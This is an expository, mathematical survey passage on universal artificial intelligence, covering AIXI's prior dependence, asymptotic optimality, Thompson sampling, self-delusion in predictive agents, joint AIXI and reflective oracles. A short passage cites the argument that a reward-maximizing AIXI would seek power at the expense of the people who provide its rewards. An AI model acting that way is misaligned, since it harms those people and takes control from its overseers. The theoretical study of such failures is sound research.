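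Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. If it plans only one step ahead, it learns to predict well, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices. Another of their priors scrambles the effects of the first $m$ actions so that every policy is optimal for an agent that lives for $m$ steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

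Pareto optimality does not rule out bad policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy does better than policy $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. A short program can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, so it is not at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment.

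The results also affect *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score by definition if the test and the agent use the same universal machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and for some machines a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

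Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude such machines. Markus Müller looked for a stationary distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, and proved that none exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine.

### Learning to act optimally

*Asymptotic optimality* is a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. An agent's *shortfall* is the difference between the best achievable value from the current history and the agent's own value. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall averaged over time does. A weakly optimal policy may keep making serious mistakes, but more and more rarely. Laurent Orseau proved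 in 2010 that AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy passes the strong test in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable. Suppose an agent can go up for a reward of 0.5 or down for a reward of 0, and discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step. If it goes down 29 times in a row, it loses a quarter of the discounted reward it could have received from then on. So if its shortfall goes to zero, there must be a time $T$ after which it never goes down 29 times in a row.

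Now consider a second environment, identical to the first until the agent goes down 29 times in a row after time $T$. From then on, going down gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, because it sees exactly what it would see in the first environment. It gets at most 0.5 per step, while going down at every step from the current one onward would give an average discounted reward of about 0.75. Its shortfall therefore stays at about 0.25 or more.

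The weak test is easier to pass, but not with every discounting scheme. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for a constant discount factor. The agent has to be incomputable, because a program could predict each action of a computable deterministic policy and reward only the other actions, much as in Putnam's argument against computable predictors. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy passes even the weak test. With these weights, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so an experiment that lasts for one planning horizon takes about as long as the agent has already been running.

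The proof for the strong test needs a fixed time after which the agent never goes down 29 times in a row, but an agent that randomizes may have no such time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with a bounded planning horizon that sometimes explores in "expeditions" of several steps. Its probability of exploring falls to zero only as the most informative expeditions stop being informative, and its shortfall then goes to zero with probability one.

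### Thompson sampling

A simpler way to randomize is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain treatments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt it to general environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
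2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contains nearly all of the remaining discount weight.
3. Update the weights and go back to step 1.

In the lever example, a Thompson sampling agent has a 0.25 probability on each draw of picking the environment where B is good, and it then pulls B. The chance that it hasn't tried B after 20 draws is 0.3%. AIXI averages the two environments before it plans, whereas Thompson sampling acts as if the environment it drew were certainly the true one.

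The agent has to follow the policy for a whole horizon because some discoveries take many steps. Suppose the environments in the up-and-down example have equal weights. If the agent drew a new environment at every step, the chance of going down on all of the next 29 steps would be one in 537 million. When it keeps the same environment for the whole horizon, the chance is one half.

Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment with positive prior weight. Suppose environment $\rho$ keeps some posterior weight while the agent lives in the true environment $\mu$. The agent will draw $\rho$ again and again and follow its best policy $\pi^*_\rho$. Since forecasts converge on the histories that the agent produces, $\rho$ and $\mu$ must come to agree about the value of this policy. They must also agree about $\mu$'s best policy $\pi^*_\mu$, which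 the agent also keeps drawing. So

$$V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu} \approx V_\rho^{\pi^*_\mu} \leq V_\rho^{\pi^*_\rho} \approx V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho},$$

and following $\rho$'s best policy is nearly as good as following $\mu$'s.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not guarantee that the shortfall vanishes with probability one. The agent can still have a large shortfall from time to time, as long as the probability of this goes to zero. If the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting satisfies further assumptions, its regret per round also goes to zero.

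Asymptotic optimality can be a poor goal when an agent cannot recover from its mistakes. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent is more than 99% sure that pulling B leads to a reward of 0 forever. About once in 400 periods, Thompson sampling draws the environment where B gives 0.9, so it will eventually pull B. If B is good, the agent has escaped the dogmatic prior. Otherwise it is trapped with a reward of 0 forever, but its shortfall is now zero because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter consider this problem unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Leike and Hutter also doubt whether asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, since it requires experiments that the agent itself expects will lose it a great deal of reward.

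### Death or ignorance

Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI loses some probability to programs that eventually stop producing percepts (observations together with rewards). A predictor can ignore or rescale the missing probability, but an agent must assign a value to a future without further percepts.

The usual formula for AIXI's value counts only the rewards received before the percepts stop. In effect, the agent treats the missing probability as a chance of dying, with death worth 0. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose instead that the missing probability means the hypothesis makes no forecast. The hypothesis then stands for a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations. They value a policy using the *Choquet integral*, which here equals the lowest expected value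 over this set.

They give an example with two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the percepts stop instead. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23.$$

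If it means ignorance, even the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, because the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. The continuations add 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, which brings it to 4/3. The agent should therefore take action 2 on this reading, although it should avoid that action on the first.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The readings can give different values if rewards can be negative. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter noted in 2016 that an agent that values death at 0 may then seek it to avoid losses. On the ignorance reading, stopping is never better than the worst possible continuation, so the agent can't avoid losses by stopping.

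Their framework also allows AIXI to maximize something other than reward. They cite the argument that a reward-maximizing AIXI would seek power, even at the expense of the people who provide its rewards. Under the death interpretation, a more general utility function must assign a value to every history, including those that end. It must also be continuous, meaning that events in the distant future have less and less effect on it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing.

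The choice of reading also affects computability. On the ignorance reading, a program can approach the value of the best policy from below if the utility is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable. This can fail on the death reading, for instance when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Rescaling the forecasts, as Solomonoff preferred, is another possibility.

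### A version that runs

AIXI is incomputable, and even with a computable mixture, exact planning takes too long. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, looking six steps ahead means considering 64⁶ futures, about 69 billion. Veness and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation by replacing both the mixture and the exact planning.

For the mixture they adapted *context-tree weighting*, an algorithm from data compression. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits. A tree might use one probability after a 0 and another after a 1, or split these cases further. Each node of the full tree estimates the probability of a 1 from the bits that followed its context, as $(n_1 + \tfrac12)/(n + 1)$ after $n_1$ ones among $n$ bits. If $P_s$ is the probability that this estimator gives to all the bits seen after context $s$,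 the mixture at that node is

$$W_s = \tfrac12 P_s + \tfrac12 W_{0s} W_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, $W_s$ is simply $P_s$. The first term covers trees that stop at this node, and the second covers trees that split it. Trees with fewer splits get more weight, which imitates AIXI's preference for short programs.

At a depth of five bits, this recursion averages exactly over 458,330 trees, but each new bit changes only six nodes. In the version for agents, the trees use actions as context for predicting percepts and do not predict the actions themselves. This speed requires a much smaller hypothesis class, which excludes any rule that depends on something further back than the trees' maximum depth.

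To plan, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture and builds a search tree from the results. It updates the mixture along each sampled future, so the search accounts for what the agent would learn, as in the calculation for lever B. As the number of samples grows, the value estimates converge to those of exact planning.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker (a simplified game with three cards) by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter called this a breakthrough that answered the criticism that the work was only theory. But the games were small, and later progress in AI came mostly from other methods. More recent work has approximated the universal mixture with neural networks. Grau-Moya and colleagues, for example, trained networks on data generated by random programs.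 Other researchers have moved much of the planning into the predictor, so the agent learns its action values instead of searching for them.

### AIXI as an upper limit

Researchers now use AIXI mainly as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, treats it as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is lower on the scale, and between the two is superintelligence, defined as outperforming large groups of human experts at nearly everything. The report measures intelligence by Legg-Hutter intelligence, but only as an informal guide. It points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it either with a method of training a language model or, after giving AIXI the same training data, with the finished model.

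The report also uses the theory to argue that current methods might achieve a great deal, because training a large network to predict varied data resembles approximating a universal mixture, and adding search and planning would bring the system closer to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They acknowledge that such theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that practical algorithms that scale are still hard to find. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own for an engineer to build a modern engine.

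Their account of exploration is more favourable to AIXI than the results above justify. They write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting automatically, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. This is true relative to its prior, but with a dogmatic prior AIXI is certain before it has explored at all. They accept that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate predictor on as much relevant data as possible, which would replace an arbitrary prior with one that reflects the real world. This would help an agent judge untried actions only if the data include the outcomes of such actions.

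Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world it predicts, or give positive weight to a world that contains another AIXI. No choice of machine can fix this, because AIXI is incomputable and its hypothesis class contains only computable environments.

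## Predicting actions and observations with one mixture

AIXI predicts its percepts but takes its own actions as given, so its model leaves out the process that produces those actions. The simplest way to include that process is to treat the whole history of actions and percepts as one string and apply Solomonoff's predictor to it. The agent then predicts the results of an action by conditioning on that action. Such an agent can mistake its own choices for evidence about hidden facts. It also loses the usual convergence guarantees, because its policy is not computable and so lies outside its hypothesis class.

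### Choices as false evidence

In the example of the prize and the frog, a predictor trained on an informed expert opened a box at random and became certain that the prize was inside. When decisions repeat, this mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues show this with five levers. One special lever pays 1 with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which lever is special pulls it 60% of the time and each other lever 10% of the time. A predictor learns from recordings of the expert, then has to act without knowing which lever is special.

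Suppose the predictor pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If lever 3 is special, the expert is six times as likely to pull it (0.6 against 0.1), and a failure is a third as likely (0.25 against 0.75). Consider the odds that lever 3 is special against the odds for any one other lever. If the predictor conditions on its own action, it uses both facts, and this ratio doubles (6 × 1/3 = 2). If it treats the action as an intervention, it uses only the failure, and the ratio falls to a third of its previous value.

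| Failures in a row on lever 3 | Probability that lever 3 is special (conditioning) | Probability that lever 3 is special (intervening) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

If the predictor gives lever 3 probability $p$ of being special, it pulls that lever with probability $0.6p + 0.1(1-p)$. After five failures, the conditioning predictor pulls lever 3 again with probability 0.54. Once it is nearly sure that a wrong lever is special, it pulls that lever 60% of the time, and the odds it gives the wrong lever over the special one typically grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round. If it treated its pulls as interventions, the same pulls would shrink those odds by about a third per round.

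Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In two of the three conditioning runs, the agent settled on a wrong lever, and in one of these it pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. In all three intervening runs, the agent pulled the special lever in at least four of the last five rounds. The intervening predictor is doing Thompson sampling, because drawing an action from its forecast is the same as drawing a hypothesis about the special lever and then acting as the expert would.

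A language model may make the same mistake when it reads its own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeat the claim.

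### Training on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, changes how the predictor learns. The network forecasts the expert's next action, then samples its own action from that forecast and takes it. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the network's loss is the logarithmic loss of its forecast on that action. Since the network chose its past actions without access to the hidden fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence about that fact. It still learns to forecast percepts from what actually happens.

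This requires an expert who can respond to situations the network has created. Recordings are not enough, because if the recorded expert pulled lever 1 and the network pulls lever 3, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with lever 3 may come from a game with a different special lever. More recordings of the same kind don't help, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to learn the right policy from recordings alone.

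*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) solves an idealized version. It assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length, a hidden fact that stays fixed within each recording, and an expert who tries every action in every situation infinitely often. One can then work out from each recording how the world responded and how the expert behaved. The agent gives more weight to recordings whose world responds as its own does, and imitates the experts in those recordings. Its own actions don't affect the weights.

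Their practical method lets the agent explore instead. One network learns to infer the hidden fact from the percepts that follow the agent's own actions. It then estimates the hidden fact behind each expert recording, and a second network learns to imitate the expert given that estimate.

Vuorio and colleagues tested trained networks on the five levers and on three simulated control tasks. In one task, the hidden fact determined which of two controls fired a spacecraft's left engine and which fired its right. In the other two, it was a running robot's target speed or its destination. Ordinary imitators with memory did much worse than imitators that received the hidden fact. Asking the expert during training largely closed this gap in all three control tasks. The method without an expert did as well as asking the expert in two tasks and nearly as well in the third.

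The researchers added noise to these tasks so that the expert's actions revealed more about the hidden fact than the world's responses did. In the lever example, a failure would have outweighed the factor of six from the action if the payoffs had been informative enough. The tests therefore show that the delusion can occur in trained networks, but they don't measure how common it is in ordinary data.

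Douglas and colleagues tested a fix that needs no expert either: training the network further on its own games. In each game, the player tries to open a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten bits of the code are always the same, while the last five change from game to game, and only the expert knows them. A small transformer trained on expert games learned to predict that the lock would open whenever a player had set the switches. After further training on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means none. The success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the network still had no access to the last five bits.

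They also describe a delusion about the agent's own future behaviour. In a game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds win for certain. A heart in the first round gives an even chance of winning, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A predictor learns from players who choose at random, and then acts by asking what a winner would have played. Random players who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time. The probability that a winner started with a diamond is therefore

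$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

The predictor usually starts with a heart, as if a random player would finish the game. It would always win after starting with a diamond, because winners who start with a diamond always continue with diamonds. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the probability of starting with a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and approaches 1. Garrabrant's algorithm that computes how likely it was to have taken each action, given that it won, produces the same sequence from 1/2 onwards.

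Douglas and colleagues prove that in a finite game with no hidden information, repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy if every action starts with a positive probability. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a transformer's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Their measure of the mismatch between the predicted player and the actual one did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a decrease only in the limit.

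### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that they call *joint AIXI*. It plans ahead as AIXI does, but takes its forecasts from Solomonoff's mixture over the whole record. After history $h$ and action $a$, it gives the next percept $e$ the probability

$$\frac{\xi(hae)}{\xi(ha)} = \sum_\nu \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(ha)}{\xi(ha)}\; \nu(e \mid ha).$$

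The fraction in the sum is the current weight of hypothesis $\nu$. It includes the probabilities that $\nu$ gave to the agent's actions, so each action moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave it higher probability. Joint AIXI therefore treats its choices as evidence, whereas ordinary AIXI leaves action probabilities out of its weights.

This changes the forecasts only because some hypotheses link the actions to the environment. Suppose instead that every hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment, and each pair's prior weight is the product of a weight for the policy and a weight for the environment. Then the action probabilities cancel, and the agent makes the same forecasts as AIXI, up to constant factors in the prior weights. Solomonoff's mixture also contains hypotheses that don't split this way, such as one in which whoever chooses the box has been told where the prize is.

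Experience can correct such a hypothesis. Suppose the box game repeats, and the mixture gives equal weight to an informed chooser and to one who picks at random. When the agent opens its first box, it expects the prize with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Once it finds a frog, it can rule out the informed chooser, and from then on it forecasts the prize with the correct probability of 0.5.

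However, the convergence theorems guarantee a correction like this only if the class contains the process that generates the whole record, including the actions. For joint AIXI, that process combines the environment with a policy that no hypothesis in the class describes. The class does contain the true environment combined with a policy that chooses between two actions by coin flips. If the environment is deterministic, dominance over this hypothesis limits the mixture's total loss to 0.69 per round plus a constant. But this bound covers actions and percepts together, so the mixture could satisfy it and still predict the percept poorly in every round.

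Little is known about the actions that joint AIXI would take, so Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them. They consider an environment that copies each action as the reward, so action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 brings a reward of 0. Each action and its reward then form a pair of identical bits, as in Lattimore and colleagues' example of a pattern that Solomonoff's predictor may fail to learn. So for some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to all the rewards so far falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture always assigns these rewards a probability of at least the prior weight of the copying environment, so the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's.

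It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever take those actions. Only an incomputable sequence of actions can cause the failure, and the best policy in this environment is to take action 1 forever. An agent that did so would produce a record of only 1s, which Solomonoff's predictor learns quickly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter get a positive result by applying Lattimore and colleagues' theorem about the normalized predictor to the joint mixture. In any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts, the probability that the normalized mixture assigns to the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this holds in random environments.

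Joint AIXI averages the hypotheses and then conditions on the actions. Another option is to condition each hypothesis on the actions first and then average the results, so that a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint one. Actions can still count as evidence within a single hypothesis, but that hypothesis loses weight if it predicts percepts badly.

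Their abstract mentions formalizing the "commonly asserted failures" of AIXI as a model of an agent that is part of its world. The theorems establish one such failure, the inability to learn under adversarial actions, and they concern the joint variant, not AIXI itself. They don't cover an agent that destroys its own hardware or misjudges changes to its own program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly treats joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach, not as a proposed solution.

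### AIXI and its own body

Informal complaints about AIXI are older. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts realistic world-models first among the problems of designing highly reliable agents. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* divides this problem into two tasks. The agent must infer from its observations a universe that contains and computes it, and learn to achieve goals there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes, and that the agent's own parts can change or work against each other.

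Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, asks how AIXI would act if there were an anvil above its head. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its future choices depend on a physical object that stores its memories. Bensinger argues that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory chips and still be confident that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories. It would stay confident because its planning formula assumes that at every later step it will remember the whole history and choose the best action. This assumption is not part of any hypothesis, so no observation can count against it.

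AIXI's defenders can reply that it only needs to predict what follows from its actions. Its class of environments contains every computable relation between actions and percepts, including the effects of most kinds of damage. For example, in one computable environment, dropping the anvil leads to a black image and a reward of 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, AIXI values this future exactly as it values death. Damage that swaps the left and right motors is also a change in how the environment responds to actions.

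AIXI might also learn about such dangers before they destroy it. A reader of Soares's 2015 post announcing his paper asked why the agent could not learn about its place in the world from its observations, for instance from sensors that measure the heat of its hardware. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Whenever it loses one machine, it can no longer see or act there, so it could work out what losing all of them would mean.

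Bensinger also considers whether trainers could lower the reward as the robot lifts the anvil, or raise it as the robot moves away from a volcano. This might keep the robot safe from dangers like those its trainers thought of, but it would not correct AIXI's assumption about its memory and future choices.

The reply is convincing for damage to sensors and motors, but weaker for damage to the computer that chooses the actions. If engineers make that computer output "left" when AIXI's formula would have chosen "right", the record contains "left". AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions, so it cannot detect that anything unusual has happened. A modified agent could recalculate its earlier choices, detect the mismatch and treat the interference as part of the environment. It might then infer from a few harmless tests that a falling anvil would interfere with its choices permanently.

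A joint mixture can represent this kind of interference directly, because it also predicts the actions. One of its hypotheses could be that the agent's choices change whenever someone touches a certain chip. However, the class cannot include the hypothesis that the choices otherwise come from joint AIXI's own calculation, because that calculation is incomputable. Experience cannot add this hypothesis to the class, so researchers have looked for classes that contain the agent from the start.

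## Reflective oracles and hypothesis classes that contain the agent

Joint AIXI lies outside the class of hypotheses that it averages, and most Bayesian agents have the same problem. An agent's behaviour depends on all its hypotheses at once, so it usually takes more computing power to calculate than any one of them. This matters most when several such agents interact, because each agent is part of the others' environment, and the convergence theorems apply only if each agent's class contains the others. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents that expect the others to use policies from that class.

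### A small class that works

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $g_t$ be the policy that cooperates until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains $g_t for every $t$, as well as the policy that never defects first.

Suppose a player believes that the opponent follows one of these policies. Once anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the player should do the same. Until then, the player should cooperate as long as the opponent seems unlikely to defect soon. This behaviour is in the class whatever the prior weights, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other.

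Adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks this property. A player might now do best to defect once, then cooperate to find out whether the opponent forgives, and choose its later moves based on the response, but no policy in the class does this. One could add this policy too, but the best response to the larger class may again lie outside it.

Two other solutions are too easy to be useful. A class with one policy per player works if those policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy a positive weight.

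### Convergence and impossibility

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem in 1993. They studied infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth and every player acts optimally on those beliefs, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching policies. In the example above, the players end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

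Later results suggested that large classes could not meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In *matching pennies*, the matcher wins 1 if the two players' coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher follows a deterministic policy, and the class also contains the policy that always shows the opposite side. If the mismatcher uses that policy, the matcher loses every round. A matcher that had learned to predict the mismatcher could win every round, so this matcher either hasn't learned to do so or doesn't act on its predictions.

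John Nachbar extended this kind of argument in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, present his result as a conflict between four conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as swapping its actions.
- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.
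- For every randomizing policy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some fixed probability.

In matching pennies and similar games, no class satisfies all four.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young published another impossibility result in 2001. They changed each payoff in a game by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. A rational player randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same value, which has probability zero after such a change. The players therefore don't randomize, and if they could predict each other, one would exploit the other. With probability one, they neither learn to predict each other nor reach a Nash equilibrium.

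### An oracle that can answer at random

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation run forever, because each simulates the other simulating it. An oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it can't answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) define an oracle that can answer such questions.

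Consider programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle. One may ask the oracle whether a program $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $T$ always halts with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must obey two rules:

$$\Pr(T = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is yes},$$

$$\Pr(T = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is no}.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. An oracle that follows these rules for every question is *reflective*.

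The oracle avoids the usual contradiction because it can randomize. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is allowed. With a threshold of 0.8, the oracle answers yes 20% of the time and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for the sentence $\chi_n$ approaches 0.80 for a similar reason, but the oracle's answers are exact.

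An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be their expected utilities, between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. With utilities of 0.6 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 0, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle says no and the agent takes action 0. The program can simulate a world that contains other agents of this kind without getting stuck in a loop, because each of them only makes a single call to the oracle.

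In matching pennies, let the matcher show heads with probability $s$ and the mismatcher with probability $r$. The formula gives $r$ for the matcher's program and $1 - s$ for the mismatcher's, so the matcher asks the oracle whether $r > 1/2$ and the mismatcher asks whether $1 - s > 1/2$. If $r$ were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads and the mismatcher would then always show tails, making $r$ zero. If $r$ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it one. Therefore $r = 1/2$, and a similar argument gives $s = 1/2$. These probabilities form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

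Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. The agents treat their choices as interventions, so they defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses two lists of numbers. One gives the probability of a yes to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. Any pair of lists determines which new pairs are acceptable:

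- If the listed probability for $T$ is above $p$, the new chance of a yes must be 1. If it is below $p$, the new chance must be 0. If it equals $p$, any chance from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
- The new probability for $T$ must follow from the old lists after one step of computation. If $T$ starts with a fair coin flip, for example, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two programs that remain. If $T$ starts by consulting the oracle, the listed chance of a yes determines the average.

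A pair of lists that is acceptable relative to itself describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that any average of two acceptable pairs is also acceptable. This requirement would fail if the oracle had to answer a definite yes or no at the threshold.

This proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that approaches one. At stage $k$, it assigns provisional probabilities to the answers to the first $k$ questions, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs for $k$ steps to look for violations of the rules. It then tries to extend these answers to the next stage, and backtracks if it can't. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the procedure revises it only finitely often. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle,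 which is therefore limit computable.

No program can use this oracle to decide which programs halt. Otherwise, a program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question about that same program, instead of asking the oracle. The program could then do the opposite with certainty, which is a contradiction.

### A mixture that belongs to its class

A reflective oracle turns the semimeasures of programs that may never halt into proper probability measures. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer as if the probability of a 1 were some number between 0.3 and 0.5. A program can find this number to any accuracy by querying the oracle in a binary search over thresholds.

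Every program with access to the oracle therefore yields a measure, and listing the programs lists the whole class. The mixture's forecasts are also computable with the oracle, so the mixture belongs to the class. The construction needs an extra step for Solomonoff's weights, which sum to less than one and which a program can only approach from below. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that reads its own code, queries the oracle about its own earlier forecasts and uses the answers to calculate the next forecast. The resulting measure dominates every member of the class.

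Putnam's diagonal argument no longer leads to a contradiction. Suppose a program uses the oracle to output whichever symbol the mixture gives the lower probability. This program is in the class, so by dominance the mixture's forecasts must converge to the program's probabilities. But if the mixture gives 1 a probability below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with certainty, so the two probabilities differ by more than 1/2. They can agree only if the mixture's forecast is eventually exactly 1/2 and the oracle breaks the tie at random. The program then outputs coin flips, for which 1/2 is the best possible forecast.

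The same construction gives a class of policies and a class of environments. A best policy for any environment in the class is computable with the oracle, because the agent can compare its actions' values as described above. The agent needs the oracle for ties, since no finite approximation can show that two values are exactly equal. The oracle may break ties at random, so this policy can be random. Deterministic best policies also exist, but they typically lie outside the class. The class of policies solves the grain-of-truth problem because it contains every computable policy and a best policy for each Bayesian agent that uses the class.

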